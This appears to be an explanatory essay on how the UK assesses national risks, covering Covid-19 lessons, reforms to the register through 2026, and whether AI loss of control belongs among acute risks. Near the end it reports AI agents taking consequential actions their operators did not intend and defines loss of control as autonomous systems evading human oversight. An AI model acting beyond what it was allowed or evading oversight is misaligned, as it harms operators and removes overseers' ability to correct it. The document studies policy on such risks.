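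Hallett agreed with the Academy that officials should give less weight to likelihood. Covid-19 is weak evidence for this, since officials had already ranked pandemic influenza as the top risk.

Katharine Hammond defended the old approach partly by citing her unit's lack of capacity. She also argued that nobody can reasonably anticipate and plan for everything. Officials therefore used the risk assessment to work out which capabilities the country needed, and relied on adapting them quickly when something they hadn't planned for happened.

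Hallett did not directly answer the point about capacity. She accepted that no government can foresee everything, and agreed with two expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably expect the UK to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on the scale of Covid-19. But she argued that using several scenarios would make planning more sophisticated, and that preparing costs far less than being unprepared.

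Hammond's defence is a better answer to a demand for dozens of scenarios than to Hallett's criticism. The 2019 NSRA already had more than 130 risks, and the missing pandemic scenario would have added one more. The adaptability Hammond relied on was also limited, because the government had no test-and-trace system that it could scale up for a pandemic.

### What Covid-19 shows about the critique

The 2019 influenza scenario had 820,000 deaths, so Covid-19 does not prove that the method ignores very large disasters. The House of Lords committee came close to treating the pandemic as proof when it compared the UK death toll with the "100 fatalities" that the government had once projected for an emerging disease.

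Covid-19 did not kill more people in the UK than the influenza scenario had allowed for. The official count was just over 225,000 deaths by June 2023, although lockdowns and vaccines had kept it down. A fairer comparison is with an epidemic that nobody tried to stop. If 80% of 67 million people had caught the virus and 0.67% to 1.18% of them had died (Hallett's range), there would have been roughly 360,000 to 630,000 deaths. Overwhelmed hospitals could have pushed the total higher, but the influenza scenario was already on the right scale.

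So officials had anticipated a large enough death toll. Their mistakes were to let one disease represent all pandemics and to plan for coping with the deaths instead of preventing them. The UK's only pandemic strategy, from 2011, aimed to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 additional deaths in 15 weeks. It assumed the country almost certainly could not contain a new virus, and it did not mention suppression, which means reducing infections enough that much of the population avoids the disease, at least for a time.

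Hancock told the inquiry that failing to plan for prevention was a much bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. He had an interest in saying so, because he had inherited the strategy and kept it for a year and a half before the pandemic. Jeremy Hunt, his predecessor as Health Secretary, agreed that the country had failed to plan for prevention. His view is more persuasive because he was criticising his own time in office. Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, "half" agreed. He thought officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but had also needed a plan in case everything else failed.

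The method was partly to blame. John Edmunds, an epidemiologist who advised the government, traced the failure to the influenza scenario, which largely left out attempts to stop the disease. Planners who read only that scenario could easily have assumed the deaths were inevitable. A second version with countermeasures, as Hilton and Baylon suggested, would have required somebody to ask which countermeasures the country had.

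More scenarios alone would not have been enough, however. In 2016 officials ran Exercise Alice, which imagined a large UK outbreak of MERS, a coronavirus disease. The House of Lords committee pointed out that the exercise raised questions about quarantine, self-isolation and protective equipment that came up again in 2020. Another exercise that year, Cygnus, concluded that the UK's plans could not cope with a severe influenza pandemic, but the government had not acted on the exercise's central lessons when Covid-19 arrived.

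These findings are only indirect evidence about AI. A pandemic was a familiar kind of emergency and already in the assessment, so Covid-19 can't show whether the entry threshold or the two-year horizon excludes dangers that have no precedent. But the problem of using one scenario for a whole class of risk also applies to AI.

In November 2025, Hallett's *Module 2 Report* gave a further reason not to expect too much from better scenarios. In early 2020, all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population caught the virus and a great many people died. Hallett still described their response as "too little, too late" and called February 2020 "a lost month". The evidence she heard suggests that locking down one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England by the start of July, 48% of the first-wave total.

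Part of Hallett's explanation is that the governments relied on misleading assurances that the UK was properly prepared. That fits the Academy's argument for assessing preparedness, provided the assessment is accurate. But governments also failed to act on dangers they knew they were not ready for. She found that a variant able to overcome immunity had come up repeatedly as the biggest strategic risk of the pandemic, and that there were still no detailed contingency plans for one when Omicron arrived in late 2021.

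## How the government changed its assessment, and where AI now stands in it

The UK government answered the House of Lords committee in March 2022 with its *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks*. It rejected only two recommendations outright, and neither was about risk assessment. One would have required operators of critical infrastructure to publish audited business continuity plans, and the other would have had the government pay volunteers for days of work they missed in an emergency. Ministers accepted much of the criticism of the NSRA, and most of the later changes to it stem from this response.

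### Changes to the method since 2022

The reply promised four changes:

- Officials would write several scenarios for a risk where this reduced uncertainty and where the different versions needed different responses.
- They would look up to five years ahead for some risks, instead of two.
- They would update risks continuously, starting with those in greatest need, instead of redoing the whole assessment at intervals.
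- They would assess chronic risks separately, with a method designed for them.

Ministers kept the two-year horizon for malicious risks because they thought the uncertainty became "unacceptably high beyond 2 years". That limit is reasonable for assessing the plans of a terrorist group that may not exist yet, but less convincing for the tools an attacker might use, since experts can often say something about where biotechnology or AI will be in five years without knowing who will want to misuse it.

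The Lords committee had also asked for a 15-year assessment of low-likelihood risks and of the most significant ones. The government did not take up this request in its reply. The closest work it mentioned was a Government Office for Science project on how long-term trends might create new risks or interact with existing ones.

Officials finished the next full assessment in autumn 2022, using 25,000 pieces of data by the Cabinet Office's count. They based the public register of August 2023 directly on it. The University of Sheffield's *Cabinet Office publishes National Risk Register following a review* credits several of the changes in that edition to the Royal Academy of Engineering's review, which a Sheffield professor led. The government declassified more information than before, moved chronic risks out of the main list, and described variations of the reasonable worst case when those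 variations required different or additional planning.

The government replied to Hallett's first report in January 2025. In an update that June, it described the NSRA as its single account of the most serious acute risks (UK Government, 2025), so chronic risks needed a separate document. The government published that document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, in July 2025, alongside a new Resilience Action Plan. The analysis, the first of its kind in the UK, covers 26 medium- and long-term risks under seven themes, including technology, biosecurity and the environment.

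The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* followed in July 2026. It has 95 entries, comprising 87 separate risks and eight of what the government calls linked scenarios. The three flooding entries show how limited this reform is. They cover different kinds of flood (tidal, river and surface-water), and none is an extreme version of another.

*The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), the Cabinet Office's report on the plan's first year, confirmed that officials now update the NSRA on a rolling basis. It also announced another review of the method, which will "consider multiple risk-scenarios" and take effect from 2027. Ministers had agreed to multiple scenarios in March 2022, so if they do apply the idea widely, it will have taken them at least five years.

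### What the longer horizon does to the matrix

By 2026, officials were assessing accidents and natural hazards over five years and malicious risks over two. They kept the same five likelihood bands they had used in 2019 for the chance of an event within a single year.

The longer time horizon moves some unlikely risks up the chart. An accident with a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, roughly the annual equivalent of Ord's estimate for AI, would have gone into the lowest band in 2019. Its chance over five years is about 0.5%, which puts it in the second-lowest band. Officials would also notice a growing danger sooner. An accident that becomes possible only in 2040 could enter the assessment in 2035 instead of 2038.

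Using different time periods makes the matrix harder to read. A cyber attack with a 10% chance over two years and a flood with a 10% chance over five years fall in the same likelihood band, although the attack is about two and a half times as likely in any given year. This makes the matrix less useful for comparing risks, which the 2019 merger was meant to allow.

### The 2021 charges, five years on

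| Charge or proposal | Position in late 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Officials discard very unlikely versions of a risk | The register still excludes "highly unlikely extremes" | Left |
| "Reasonable worst case" is unclear | The 2026 guide gives no cut-off for "highly unlikely" | Left |
| The horizon is too short | Five years for accidents and hazards, two for malicious risks | Partly met |
| The impact scale has no higher levels | It still stops at 5 | Left |
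| One scenario stands for a whole class | Eight linked scenarios, with a review under way | Partly met |
| The assessment separates risks that interact | Departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones | Partly met |
| Nobody assesses vulnerability | An internal assessment of response capabilities, separate from the matrix | Partly met |
| Create a Chief Risk Officer | No such post | Left |
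| Create an independent institute | Panels of outside experts, convened by the Cabinet Office | Partly met |

The cap on the impact scale is the oddest omission, because officials could add levels without having to forecast anything.

In its 2026 guide, the government argues that leaving out the most extreme outcomes allows preparations that are "both proportionate and effective". It also points to the stockpiles and response teams that the country keeps for any emergency. This is the old defence of reasonable worst-case scenarios as a planning tool, and it does not explain why the same scenarios should also decide which risks the guide lists as the country's most significant.

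Officials have gone further in assessing vulnerability. The National Capabilities Assessment, an internal exercise, compares 23 response capabilities with the reasonable worst-case scenarios in the government's planning assumptions. In 2026 the government set up its first dedicated team to challenge the assessment's findings. This is close to what "Future Proof" asked for. But because the assessment relies on those scenarios, it also leaves out anything officials discounted when they wrote them.

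Progress on interacting risks is harder to judge. In 2022 ministers promised exercises on how one emergency can set off another. In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee found in *Are we ready?* that most plans still dealt with only one crisis at a time, such as a power cut or a cyber attack. The committee called the plans "largely out of date" and thought the government seemed complacent.

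### Who checks the government's work

In 2022 ministers put off deciding on a Chief Risk Officer and on the Lords committee's proposed Office for Preparedness and Resilience. They wanted to wait for the Covid-19 Inquiry and an internal review of crisis management, and they worried that a new body might make the people already responsible for each risk less accountable. The worry is fair, since a department could start to treat its risks as the new body's job. Ord's version, with a named minister for every risk, would have reduced that danger.

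The government reorganised its existing structures instead. The Resilience Framework of December 2022 provided for a Head of Resilience, and in 2025 the Cabinet Office combined its long-term resilience staff with its crisis response unit in a COBR Directorate. Departments still lead on their own risks. The Cabinet Office has also appointed five Chief Resilience Officers, but they work with local resilience forums and have no authority over central government departments.

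The Cabinet Office has committed to having panels of experts from outside government examine plans for the emergencies with the greatest impact. It ran a pilot in December 2025, and in July 2026 it was still preparing the full programme. The panels could do much of the auditing that Ord wanted, but they would be less independent than his institute because the Cabinet Office runs them and could stop convening them.

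Parliament still recommends putting a senior official in charge. UK Parliament's *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks* (2026), which announced the November report, lists a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience among the main recommendations. A Chief Resilience Officer, with the rank of a department's top civil servant, would support the minister.

### Severe pandemics and engineered pathogens

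The government has corrected its worst mistake of 2019, which was to tie the register's pandemic scenario to influenza. The register now describes a "disease X", the World Health Organization's term for a pathogen nobody has identified yet. The Cabinet Office says planning now covers all five routes by which diseases spread. The government also held Exercise Pegasus, the largest pandemic exercise in UK history, and used its early findings in a new preparedness strategy in March 2026.

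The UK Health Security Agency's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (HSRA, 2026) now supplements the register with a more detailed comparison of major health risks over the next five years. Like the register, it uses one reasonable worst case for each risk, but it includes a pandemic caused by a new coronavirus, the scenario whose absence Hallett condemned.

The size of the scenario has changed much less than its cause. It assumes that up to half the population falls ill, as the influenza scenario did in 2019. HM Government acknowledges that the true share could be higher or lower, but gives the pandemic a single score of catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years, or about 1% to 5.6% a year. Hancock's briefing gave a likelihood of 3% a year for pandemics of any severity. That figure falls inside the government's range, so the range is too wide to show whether officials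 scored the worst case or pandemics in general.

In July 2020, the critics proposed three disease scenarios. The register now has rough equivalents of two of them, the pandemic entry and a separate entry for emerging infectious diseases such as Ebola. The guide describes nothing like the third, a disease that is both uncontained and highly lethal. That omission matters most for engineered pathogens, because a designer could in principle combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

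An engineered pandemic also doesn't fit neatly into the register's categories. The pandemic entry applies whatever the pathogen's origin, so the response plans should be useful for both natural and engineered outbreaks. The register has separate entries for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks, which officials assess over a two-year horizon because they are malicious. Neither kind of entry gives ministers a likelihood for a deliberate global pandemic. The government handles such threats mainly through its 2023 Biological Security Strategy, which aims to make the country resilient to a range of biological risks by 2030. The Cabinet Office reports progress on all 15 of the strategy's outcomes.

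### AI as a chronic risk

AI first appeared in the register in 2023. Tech Monitor, a trade publication, reported that the government described AI's risks as "spanning chronic and acute" and gave harmful misinformation and lost economic competitiveness as examples. Critics said at the time that ministers did not know how to deal with the dangers. Officials have since settled on the chronic label, which the 2025 register uses for AI. The separate analysis published that year includes AI among the 26 chronic risks it covers.

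In February 2026 an MP or peer asked the Cabinet Office whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Dan Jarvis, the minister who replied, did not promise to add any (Jarvis 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*). He said that officials keep the register's scenarios under review so that they are the most appropriate for emergency planning, and that the chronic risks analysis covers AI. He also said that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has its own AI risk register, which includes loss of control.

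The July 2026 edition kept to this approach. Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks, and HM Government's guide accounts for all of them:

- a cyber attack on water infrastructure
- a cyber attack on data infrastructure
- other disruption to data infrastructure
- a digital resilience failure, like the global IT outage of July 2024
- interference in the democratic process
- disruption to the criminal justice system
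- accidental damage to the gas network

None is an AI scenario. The guide describes AI as a chronic risk that also worsens other risks, mainly by making cyber attacks faster and easier to launch. The published register omits some highly sensitive risks, so the classified assessment could include an AI scenario.

The official reasoning depends on the definitions of acute and chronic risk. An acute risk is a discrete event that needs an emergency response, while a chronic risk gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. Much of what worries people about AI, such as lost jobs and declining trust, fits the definition of a chronic risk well. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute ones they are responsible for. This requirement should pick up an AI-assisted attack on a power station, but it would miss a catastrophe that starts with an AI system escaping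 control, unless that catastrophe resembled a risk already on the list.

The department's own register only partly fills the gap. It shows that someone in government is thinking about loss of control. But if the risk appears only there, its consequences do not feed into the national planning assumptions, and ministers cannot compare it with a pandemic or a national power cut on the same chart.

Events in 2026 made it harder to defend classifying AI as a chronic risk. In *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament in September that AI agents had taken consequential actions over the summer that their operators did not intend. OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's own AI Security Institute had all reported cases. These incidents were far from catastrophic, but they weaken one old reason for leaving AI out of the assessment. The 2019 method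 set aside risks with too little evidence to assess, and officials now have incidents to study.

In October, Narayan announced a specialist capability to respond to major incidents involving AI agents (*Artificial Intelligence Policy*, 2026). The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) warned that such an incident could unfold "quicker and wider" than the incidents governments are designed to handle. It also said ministers would consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities against loss of control, which it defined as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. A fast-moving incident that needs a dedicated response team is an acute risk under the government's definition.

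The old objection about guesswork still applies, and the House of Lords Library notes high uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of loss of control. Forecasting is hard even for narrower abilities. Narayan told Parliament that the length of cyber tasks AI models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had exceeded that trend. At that rate, task length would grow about 28-fold in two years, so a scenario could be badly out of date before planners had finished using it. Rolling updates help keep scenarios current but don't provide estimates of their probability.

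Others have attempted assessments anyway. In Australia in 2025, 64 experts rated five AI threats using the UK's method, which shows that the method can be applied to AI, though not that the ratings are reliable. In the United States, a 2022 law required an assessment of global catastrophic risks, which the research organisation RAND published in 2024. It covered AI alongside hazards such as nuclear war, severe pandemics and asteroid impacts. Limiting an assessment to global catastrophes has an advantage over the British register, because floods and heatwaves don't draw attention away from AI.

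A scenario would be useful even if its likelihood were very uncertain, because officials would have to work out how to respond when writing it. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*, a record of a House of Lords exchange in January 2026, quotes the AI Security Institute's warning of a worst case with "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Planners could ask who would detect such an event and who could order a company to shut a system down. Neither question has a good answer yet. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* concluded that the most capable models were advancing faster than the ability to manage their risks. The gaps it examined in the UK's approach included the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous systems.
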